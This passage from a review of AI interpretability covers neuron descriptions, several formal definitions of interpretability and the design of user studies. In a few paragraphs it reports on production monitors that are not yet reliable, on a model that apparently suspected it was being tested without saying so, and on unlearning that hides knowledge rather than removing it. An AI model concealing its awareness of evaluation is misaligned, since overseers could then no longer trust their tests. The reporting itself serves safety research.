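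Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are useful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

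These results weaken the case for redesign in the dispute with Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues' objection to sparse autoencoders doesn't apply to neurons, because they are the model's own units, although a researcher can still describe a neuron wrongly. And if most neurons already have one main function, a designer gains less by forcing them to have one.

But Cammarata's best result, the retrained InceptionV1, came from changing the architecture. Nobody made those changes for interpretability, so they support the view that training for capability can produce readable networks. They also show that design affects readability, as advocates of built-in explanations say.

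### Readable parts and the whole model

Critics doubt that readable neurons would be enough to understand the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises two reactions that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

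Part of the problem is the sheer number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a reader can ignore most neurons at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons had to stay on in 23 open models to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number required for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of this kind that the group tested, though in one only by a factor of 1.4.

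The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a component that is always active. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the same model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. These findings don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the group plans to test next.

The effects of separate interventions also can't simply be added together. Suppose two neurons can each supply the fact that Paris is in France. Each appears to have no effect when switched off alone, but switching off both makes the model fail. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs to test, and larger groups add many more combinations. Real models have backups of this kind. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

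Causal post-hoc work can give good evidence that a particular part of a model contributes to a particular behaviour, but researchers have no method for combining many such findings into an account of the whole. For example, they can't infer from a collection of known circuits that the model has no harmful ones. They can draw that kind of conclusion about a fully readable additive model, because its curves cover everything it computes.

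### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim, in Lindsey's description, to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. This had proven difficult, and on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted actions. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

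Translating internal activity into text has gone better. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show why, because their tool sometimes invents details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Its descriptions usually get the theme right, so the researchers look for claims that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other methods.

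Claims about what a model suspects are harder to check because nobody can look up the answer. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested and didn't mention it. The researchers checked that these signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something real, but it doesn't establish how often the tool misses a suspicion. Anyone relying on a monitor as the main defence would need to know how often it does.

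Rudin's objection to imitations also applies here. A description that captures 60–80% of the variation in the activations could leave out what an investigator needs. The tool is valuable when people use it to suggest causes and then check them, as with the Russian replies, even if many of its suggestions are wrong.

### Using each kind of model to test the other

Researchers can use both approaches. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats sparse training and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, alongside sparse autoencoders, as parts of one toolkit.

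Post-hoc tools can check whether a self-interpretable model works as its designers intended. In the toy bird classifier, a researcher could train a probe to predict the foliage behind the bird from the value for "crest". If the probe succeeds, there is concept leakage. Researchers have run a comparable check on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the models' neurons helped to show how.

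Self-interpretable models can supply known answers for testing post-hoc tools. Researchers already do something similar when they train a model to misbehave and ask an auditor to find the cause. AI agents with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool did better at this than agents without it. In these tests, the researchers know what they trained into the model but not how the model carries it out, which they would also know if the model were self-interpretable.

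For example, the toy classifier computed the cardinal's score as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2. A tool that measures how much each concept added to the score should return 0.9 for the red breast, 0.3 for the crest and 0.6 for the black face. A gradient method should return 1, 3 and 2, which ranks the crest first instead of last. Both results are correct because the tools measure different things, but with a real black box it would be hard to tell such a disagreement from an error. A tool that fails on this small model can't be trusted with a large language model, but one that passes may still fail when thousands of neurons interact and can take over each other's functions.

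## The case for judging explanations by what people can do with them

A third group of researchers objects that the other two groups look mainly at the model. They treat interpretability as a relation between a model, a person and a task, so no architecture is interpretable by construction. For example, a radiologist can check the ten clinical concepts in the knee X-ray model against the image, but a patient deciding about surgery may not know what half of them mean.

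Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even Rudin accepts part of this view. She co-authored *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which argues that explainability is not a property of the model alone. However, that paper is about post-hoc explanations and still favors interpretable models where they are feasible.

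A model's architecture limits how well people can understand it. In the strictest sense that Lipton considers, a model is transparent if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. People differ in what they find reasonable, but probably by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and nobody will work through billions of weights. A design can therefore rule out this kind of understanding, but it can't guarantee that a particular person will achieve it.

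### One word for several aims

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability only when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about, and that different people care about different things.

One of his examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. This matched past records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed treatment most, asthma patients would get less treatment, and the prediction would stop being true.

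The hospital needs to know whether the model's predictions will still hold once it acts on them. A medical researcher wants to know what causes deaths. A doctor may only want useful information, such as similar past cases, and a patient who is sent home wants grounds to contest the decision. The same explanation can help one of these people and mislead another. If it shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, the hospital learns that acting on the predictions could be unsafe, but a researcher might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

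Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and that anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that the explanation serves that purpose.

### What people ask of an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to each other. The main finding is that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the alternative that didn't happen the foil.

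People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why something happened. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the questioner expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. Once we know the foil, the answer can be short. If a classifier labels a picture "spider" and the user expected "beetle", the explanation only needs to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six.

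A list of contributions doesn't supply this kind of answer by itself. The toy bird classifier scored its photograph 2.2 for tanager and 1.8 for cardinal. To find out why it didn't choose the cardinal, a birdwatcher can subtract the cardinal's weights from the tanager's:

0.9 × (3 − 1) + 0.1 × (−2 − 3) + 0.3 × (−1 − 2) = 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4

Only the first term, for the red breast, favours the tanager. But "because its breast is red" doesn't help someone who already knows that both birds are red. It would be more helpful to say that the model detected almost no crest, since a crest would have changed the prediction. The table contains this information, but someone has to select it. This is why Miller distinguishes finding the causes of an event from explaining it to someone.

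Miller also reports that people expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, find statistics unsatisfying without a cause to explain them, and adapt explanations to what they think the listener already believes. These findings come from everyday explanations and don't fit every use of AI. For example, an auditor who has to check that a bail model never uses race needs a complete account.

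### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. For the pneumonia model, their three levels could look like this:

- **Real users, real task** (application-grounded): doctors decide which patients to admit, with and without explanations, and researchers count how many of the model's mistakes they catch.
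- **People, simplified task** (human-grounded): laypeople read short patient descriptions and predict whether the model will rate each patient high or low risk. They need no medical training, because the question is about the model.
- **No people** (functionally grounded): researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people understand shallow trees better.

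Tests without people are reasonable when earlier studies have shown that people understand that kind of model, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that researchers' claims match their tests. Counting branches, for example, can show that a method finds smaller decision trees, but not that doctors will understand them.

Few papers test explanations on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in just 128 of 18,254 papers. The count is probably a little low, because they checked only the 253 papers that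 used terms suggesting human involvement.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. To find out what the explanation contributes, researchers subtract how well people do without it:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. Participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In a second version of the test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of that input.

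This second version also suits language models, whose exact wording nobody could predict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people predict a model's answers to altered questions better after reading the model's own explanations.

In a hypothetical test, a hospital gives two groups of nurses different explanations of the pneumonia model. Before and after studying explained examples, each nurse predicts whether the model will rate each of 40 new patients as high or low risk. Explanation A is the same for every patient: "The model considered age, blood pressure and medical history." Explanation B names the factor that decided each patient's rating, for example "Low risk because of asthma. Without asthma, the rating would be high."

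| | Correct without | Correct with | Gain | Trust without (1–5) | Trust with (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 26 of 40 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Explanation B | 26 of 40 (65%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 15 points | 3.1 | 2.4 |

Explanation A doesn't help nurses predict how the model's ratings differ between patients, so the gain is zero. Their trust still rises because the factors it lists sound sensible. Explanation B helps nurses predict the model's ratings, but their trust falls because they can see that the model treats asthma as a favorable sign. If the hospital went by the trust ratings, it would choose A and miss the problem.

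In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report an experiment on when to claim a US pension. People were about as satisfied with an AI agent that gave empty, or "placebic", explanations as with one that gave useful ones.

### Objections to relying on user studies

User studies are slow, and small ones are imprecise. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation using 2,166 responses from trained students. Their margins of error were still roughly 8 to 13 percentage points either way, so a real gain of five points could easily go unnoticed.

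Some researchers replace the people with language models, which are much cheaper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two problems with this. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, and chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A language model that always gave the true answer should therefore score 50%. But a language model that saw only the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. It was solving the task itself and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed its predictions very little.

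Replacing names such as "surgeon" with "Class 1" makes the language model learn from the explanations, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing which name belongs to which number. Poché and colleagues built an explanation that did only this, and it beat every real concept-based explanation they tested. They recommend including it as a baseline so that automated tests can at least detect this problem.

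Results with people also depend on who takes part and what task they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a doctor at the bedside has little time to read an explanation, while a scientist may have days. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that people preferred one style of explanation when predicting an AI's answers and another when making the decisions themselves. They suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanations, while people making decisions can ignore them.

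If interpretability is a relation, we should expect this variation. But it also means that no single study can certify a model for everyone, which is a serious drawback for foundation models because they have many users and tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that a few factors, such as the time available, the user's expertise and the number of items in the explanation, will predict which results carry over to other users and tasks.

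The most serious objection is that false explanations can do well in user studies if they are persuasive. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful ones did. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in a positive way.

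Measuring performance instead of trust removes part of this problem. But an explanation can help people predict a model and still be wrong about how it works. Telling people that COMPAS scores depend on race, for example, might help them predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses race. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately, on the model itself. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of one that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step.

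### What a good study controls

A study needs a comparison group to measure how much an explanation helps. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement in their second round to the explanations, but people could also improve because they are seeing the same examples again. *CoAX* (2026) has a separate group that never sees explanations. If such a group of nurses improved from 65% to 70% in the second round, only 10 of the 15 points gained with explanation B would be due to the explanation.

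Studies that measure satisfaction or trust also need a group with empty explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski and colleagues argue that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none, although their pension experiment didn't show this. When the task is a real decision, Buçinca and colleagues add a group that works without AI to test whether the AI helps.

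The choice of test cases matters as much. Hase and Bansal test people on new cases because some explanations reveal the model's output for the case they explain. LIME's, for instance, include a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also balance cases the model gets right with cases it gets wrong. Otherwise, if a diagnostic model is right 90% of the time, a good doctor could predict 90% of its outputs just by diagnosing the patients. With a balanced set, the same doctor would score 50%. Participants also have to answer every question, or an explanation that covers only a few easy cases will look better than it is.

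Researchers should decide how many participants they need before they start a study. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed about 53 people in each of six groups for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It also reports that 71% of its participants had less than moderate familiarity with AI, so readers know whom the results apply to. *CoAX* screened out 165 people who failed a comprehension test and kept 335, so its results describe only people who understood the interface. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, calls for standard reporting guidelines because the effects of explanations usually vary between groups and tasks.

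The way researchers observe people can also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to think aloud while making decisions, the participants' preferences looked more like those from the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud can help show how people reason, but researchers should measure performance in a separate session where participants work as they usually do.

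## Whether one definition of interpretability can serve the field

Lipton advised that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Several groups have since defined interpretability precisely enough to test a model against their definition. Even quite simple models can meet one definition and fail another, mostly because some definitions concern how a network computes and others concern what its parts mean to a person.

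### Definitions based on construction

Ji and colleagues define a self-interpretable network as one whose architecture builds in interpretability and whose constraints, suited to the domain, enforce it. The constraints matter because even when a network computes a separate contribution for each feature, that contribution can contain information about other features. Some designers therefore require the contribution weights to be non-negative and sum to one, while others limit each prediction to exactly K features.

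Each of these constraints is precise, but the definition doesn't specify which ones are enough to make a model interpretable. Attention weights, for example, are non-negative and add up to one, yet they proved doubtful as explanations.

Gao and colleagues' causal test is more precise, since it requires the interpretable parts to lie on the path to the output. But someone must already have decided which parts are interpretable, because every weight in an ordinary network also lies on that path. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, an ordinary language model has interpretable parts all along the path and would pass the test. Gao and colleagues exclude it only because they also require designers to build the transparency in. In principle, two identical networks could be classified differently because they were produced in different ways.

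### Variables that mean what their names say

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability relative to one particular person's concepts, because people differ in the words they understand. The paper treats explanation as communication, which works only if the model and the person mean the same thing by each word.

Imagine that a birdwatcher has a knob for each of her own concepts and can watch the model's variables while she turns them. If she turns the crest knob and one variable rises, she can call that variable "crest". Marconato and colleagues call the model aligned with her if this works for every variable that its explanations use. In symbols, each such variable has the form

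Mⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Mⱼ is the variable, Hᵢ is the one human concept it matches, Nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is the function that links them. As long as the crest stays the same, the variable must not move when she turns any other knob. And as the crest gets bigger, the variable's average value must either always rise or always fall.

Without the rule about direction, a variable could depend only on the crest and still read 0.2 for a small crest, 0.9 for a medium one and 0.4 for a large one. It would contain the right information, but the birdwatcher couldn't tell what a higher reading meant.

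An aligned variable can't leak, because no other property can change it. Comparing a variable with labels isn't enough to detect leakage, since a crest score can agree with every label and still be slightly higher when there are leaves behind the bird.

Alignment also reduces the number of labelled examples needed to match a model's variables to a person's concepts. That number grows in proportion to the number of concepts when the variables are aligned, but it can double with every yes-or-no concept when they are tangled. For the 112 attributes in the bird dataset, aligned variables would need something like a hundred examples, while tangled ones could need more than 10³³ in the worst case.

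However, an aligned explanation can still be unfaithful. Alignment also doesn't guarantee understanding, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge, because people can be inattentive or get too much information at once. Most explanations don't need perfect alignment either. For example, if a model sorts apples by ripeness, its concept of red has to match the user's, but its concept of blue doesn't.

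Measuring interpretability is harder. Marconato and colleagues found no existing measure that suits concepts that affect one another, such as the temperature and colour of heated metal. Any measure also needs labels from the person concerned, and a hospital could hardly collect these from every patient.

### Predicting the model as the test

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that existing definitions aren't "actionable", because nobody can derive a design from them. Their own definition formalises the idea that people understand a model if they can work out its answers. A model m is interpretable to a user h under a translation τ if

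τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. On the left, the model answers and somebody translates the answer into the user's terms. On the right, somebody translates the input and the user works out the answer. For the bird classifier, the birdwatcher would have to reach "cardinal" exactly when the model does. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance.

The definition covers every kind of model, which is also its weakness. Barbiero and colleagues accept that in principle any function is interpretable, given a suitable translation and user. For example, the translation could run the model on the photograph and write the species in the margin. The birdwatcher would then satisfy the equation by reading out the answer, without learning anything. To exclude bad translations, the researchers require a word and its translation to apply to the same objects. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum"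 but not "unum", which means "one".

Checking the equation for every input is usually impossible. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is actually about fifty orders of magnitude smaller, but still far too many to check. They therefore replace the pixels with a smaller set of concepts that keeps the information about the answer.

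A smaller set can still be too big, since the bird network's 112 attributes allow 2¹¹² combinations, more than the tiny image does. The birdwatcher can manage only because she knows that the last step is a weighted sum, so she needs only the weights, not the whole table.

### Four symmetries and a student who can't do XOR

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, make that kind of knowledge a requirement. A symmetry is a transformation that preserves something, as rotating a circle preserves its shape. They hypothesise that four symmetries are enough to define interpretability. Inference equivariance is one of them, and the others each exclude some popular methods:

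- Information invariance means that the model keeps only the input information that the task needs. Feature attributions such as LIME's don't guarantee this, because they work on the original inputs.
- Concept-closure invariance means that words apply to the same objects for the model and the user. Decision trees and additive models fail this if their inputs are pixels.
- Structural invariance means that the model belongs to a class of functions the user can reason about. Sparse autoencoders fail, and so does a concept bottleneck with an ordinary neural network between the concepts and the label.

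Structural invariance depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that computes "one or the other, but not both", which programmers call XOR. Its score is

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The score is β when the inputs are equal and α + β when they differ.

Suppose a student can reason only with weighted sums. In any weighted sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For this model, that would require 2β = 2α + 2β, which is true only if α is zero and the inputs don't matter, so the student can't reproduce the model. A researcher who can also use the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can reproduce it exactly. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

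### The bounded user and three premises

A few months later, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, described the user in more detail. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word fits an object, and limited time or computing power. The user might score a fruit 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", which multiply to give 0.27 for "round and small". The theory rests on three premises about what this user needs, each expressed as a symmetry.

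The model and the user must agree on what each word means. If a change g to an object z raises the user's score for a word, it must also raise the model's:

if c_user(g·z) > c_user(z), then c_model(g·z) > c_model(z)

For example, enlarging an apple must raise the model's score for "size", but by any amount, since units are arbitrary. This requirement excludes concepts whose scores move in the wrong direction, and models that work directly on pixels.

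The concepts must also determine the output. If a change leaves every concept score the same, the output must stay the same too:

if c(g·z) = c(z), then f(g·z) = f(z)

A model that recognises apples because they are small and round can't change its answer when only the background changes. This condition rules out an unrestricted residual, such as the foliage path in the toy bird classifier.

Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. For a user who reasons in straight lines, the condition is

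f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every step δ. A straight line passes. The curve c² fails, because the average on the right comes to c² + δ². Users who can follow other kinds of function get other equations.

Barbiero and colleagues used the condition on word meanings to test three vision-language models, which process images and text together. They coloured a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and had each model judge which of two copies was redder. The models mostly disagreed with each other and often got the order wrong. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, could give a different answer when the copies swapped places. This matters in practice because researchers often use such models to label concepts automatically.

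They then corrected Moondream2's ranking without retraining the model. They matched each picture to the most similar example in a series already sorted by redness, which put the pictures in perfect order. The model had the right information but didn't use it properly when it answered. At least for a simple concept, the definition led to both a test and a fix.

### Five conditions with a tolerance

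Guide Labs defines interpretability for a chosen question, such as which concepts led to a given word. Madsen and colleagues treat a concept as a pair: a variable in the model, and a card that describes the variable to people with a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. A model is inherently interpretable for the question if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

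- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a tolerance ξ, how an intervention will change the output.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
- Interpretation: each card accurately describes what its variable encodes.
- Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

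The formula for agreement is

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change in the output's score and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the explanation predicts before anyone runs the altered model. In the toy bottleneck, "crest" has a weight of 3 for the cardinal. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 should therefore add 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The cardinal's score does rise by exactly 2.7, from 1.8 to 4.5, so ξ can be zero.

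Whether a model counts as inherently interpretable always depends on the question, the set of interventions, ξ and ζ. Madsen and colleagues write that it is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". A language model trained on text with hidden words could qualify for the question of which input words mattered, even if it has no named concepts. If ξ is high enough and ζ is zero, agreement and coverage hold for any model. "Inherently interpretable" therefore means little without the values of ξ and ζ, and the definition gives no number for interpretation, the condition that depends most on people.

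Because this definition uses coverage, it is more lenient about residuals than the Standard Interpretable Model. With the foliage residual included, the concepts supply 2.2 of the tanager's 10.2 points, or about 22%. By this simple measure, the classifier would fail if ζ were 50% and pass if it were 20%. Under the symmetry account, any effect of the foliage on the output that doesn't pass through the concepts is a violation.

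### Three models under seven definitions

Three hypothetical models show where the definitions differ. The first is a linear model that a bank trained on anonymised loan data. It computes 2 × V17 − V42 + 3 × V88, and the applicant doesn't know what the codes stand for. The second is a concept bottleneck model for birds that ends in a weighted sum. Its crest score is slightly higher when there are leaves behind the bird. The third is a network trained so that most of its weights are zero. A circuit of a dozen units carries out one of its behaviours, and nobody has labelled the units.

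*The Standard Interpretable Model* gives general verdicts on linear regression, concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse networks. The other entries come from applying each definition's wording to these examples.

| Definition | Linear model with coded names | Bottleneck that leaks | Small circuit without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: built-in structure | Out of scope, as it isn't a neural network | Passes | Probably fails, as no explanation comes with the prediction |
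| Gao and colleagues: causal necessity | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Marconato and colleagues: alignment | Depends on what the codes stand for | Fails | Depends on what the units respond to |
| Barbiero and colleagues, 2025: inference equivariance | Passes for anyone who can do the sum | Passes if the user gets the concept scores, may fail if she gets only the photograph | Passes for anyone who can trace the circuit |
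| Barbiero and colleagues, January 2026: four symmetries | Fails until someone decodes the names | Unclear | Fails until someone matches the units to concepts |
| Barbiero and colleagues, June 2026: three symmetries | Fails all three | Partly meets the first, meets the other two | Fails all three |
| Madsen and colleagues: five conditions | Fails interpretation | Fails interpretation | Fails interpretation, and perhaps validity |

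#### The coded linear model

Suppose the bank reveals that V17 is monthly income, V42 is existing debt and V88 is years in the current job. With accurate cards for these features, the model meets the condition it failed under Guide Labs' definition, although the model itself hasn't changed. Under Marconato and colleagues' definition, V17 was already aligned with the applicant's concept of income before the bank revealed what it meant.

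In their symmetry account, Barbiero and colleagues mark linear regression as failing all three symmetries because it assumes that its inputs are already the user's concepts and does nothing to ensure it. Optimal sparse decision trees, which Rudin helped to develop, get the same marks. But a particular linear model can pass by the account's own formulas. If its inputs are age and number of prior arrests, and the user understands both, then the inputs are the concepts, the output depends on nothing else, and a weighted sum satisfies the straight-line equation. The marks seem to reflect what a design guarantees for any data, so they are a poor guide to a particular model.

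#### The leak

Marconato et al. and Guide Labs both reject the leaky bottleneck. Guide Labs describes a variable that encodes "sports" plus hidden information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, so agreement holds, but a card that lists only "sports" is incomplete because it omits the gender information.

The three symmetries can miss a leak like this. The condition on word meanings only compares objects that the user scores differently. For a yes-or-no concept such as "has a crest", the model only has to score every crested bird above every uncrested one. Suppose crested birds score 0.9 with leaves behind them and 0.7 without, and uncrested birds score 0.2 with leaves and 0.1 without. The order is right, so the crest score meets the condition, but it also reveals whether there are leaves.

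The condition that concepts determine the output doesn't rule out leakage either. The leaves change the crest score, which is one of the concepts, so the output may change too. A leaky bottleneck can therefore satisfy all three symmetries. Adding Marconato and colleagues' rule that only the crest may change the crest score would exclude this kind of leakage.

#### The unlabelled circuit

The small circuit easily passes the causal test but fails the symmetry account completely. As Barbiero and colleagues put it, weight sparsity constrains how a model computes but not what its components mean. Whether this failure matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know which connection causes a bug can trace a dozen unnamed units, but a loan applicant couldn't do anything with a diagram of them. Marconato and colleagues' definition leaves open whether the circuit is interpretable, because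 someone who experimented with it might still discover that each unit tracks one familiar concept.

### Whether a definition can be actionable and general

The textbook author Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues reply that most of their symmetries contain the user as a variable, so the formula can be universal even though users differ. This is a fair reply, since a formula for a safe drug dose can apply to everyone and still depend on the patient's weight.

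Applying the definition requires knowing which class of functions a user can reason about, and nobody has a good way to measure that. The January paper assumes the class is given. In the June theory, a different set of premises leads to a different theory of interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to changing Euclid's postulates and getting a different geometry. The procedure for constructing definitions is therefore general, but the tests and designs come from one particular set of premises.

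The same pattern appears in the 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues. Before they restrict the translation, the definition covers every function. It becomes useful once they require that words apply to the same objects for the model and the user, and whether they do depends on the particular user.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, researchers can establish how interpretable a model is by analysis or measurement, without a user study. They leave the choice of premises to user studies and similar research. This division is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on the premises. If a hospital wrongly assumes that its nurses reason in weighted sums, it will get an exact result that doesn't apply to them.

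The straight-line equation doesn't capture the premise behind it, that users have limited time and computing power. Barbiero and colleagues say that nobody can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, but a weighted sum of a thousand concepts satisfies the equation just as well as a sum of three. In their comparison, they credit Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model, with meeting this symmetry, although it has about 33,000 named concepts. Elsewhere they write that even 500 would be hard for a person to inspect. A separate limit on the number of concepts would fix this, but someone would have to choose the limit for each kind of user.

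Their main theoretical claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, also needs qualifying. They avoid the trade-off by adding a residual to a concept model but training the concept part on its own error, so that switching off the residual leaves exactly the model they would have trained without it. This improves on an ordinary residual, which can learn during training what the concept part would otherwise have learned.

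But the complete model violates their second symmetry, because its output still changes when the residual changes and the concepts don't. By their own argument from information theory, a model that obeys this symmetry has less information to predict with whenever the concepts omit something useful. The guarantee therefore covers only the part of the model that remains when the residual is off, not the complete model that achieves the accuracy.

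The set of requirements hasn't settled either. In January 2026 the hypothesis was that four symmetries are enough. The June paper's theory has three, and the paper lists whether these are exhaustive as an open challenge.

Even so, the general approach has been useful for comparing methods that otherwise have no shared terminology. Barbiero and colleagues compared more than fifty methods and found that none guarantees through its architecture that the model's concepts mean what people think they mean. The best ones encourage this match during training or correct mismatches afterwards. Researchers who each used their own definition would have had trouble noticing that all the methods lack this guarantee.

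### Definitions for one task

Alternatively, each field could define interpretability for its own purposes. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) do this for models that set insurance premiums in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. They point out that broad definitions, such as the ability to explain a model in understandable terms, leave too much room for disagreement. For instance, people understand in general how neural networks operate but still call them black boxes.

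Under one definition from insurance, an interpretable pricing model meets a set of domain-specific requirements that make cause and effect within it transparent and easy for people to understand. The paper that gives this definition adopts six requirements, covering both interpretability and practical use. The model should show exactly how each rating factor, such as a driver's age, affects the price, and which factors interact and how. It should also rank the factors by importance and leave out those that hardly matter. The practical requirements include smoothness and monotonicity. For example, an insurer may want the price never to fall as the number of past claims rises.

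These requirements go directly into training. Laub and colleagues choose a family of functions with the right form and then minimise

average error + ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + …

where each P is a penalty for breaking one requirement and each ω sets how much that requirement counts against accuracy. The result is a neural additive model with extra restrictions. Nobody has to know what its individual weights mean, as long as the model meets the list.

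An actuary can check such a list without a theory of the user, and the list can include properties that no general definition would, such as monotonicity, which is important for premiums but irrelevant to bird photographs. Even Barbiero and colleagues, who want a universal definition, treat monotonicity as essential in medical risk scoring and rule out unconstrained neural networks there, however accurate.

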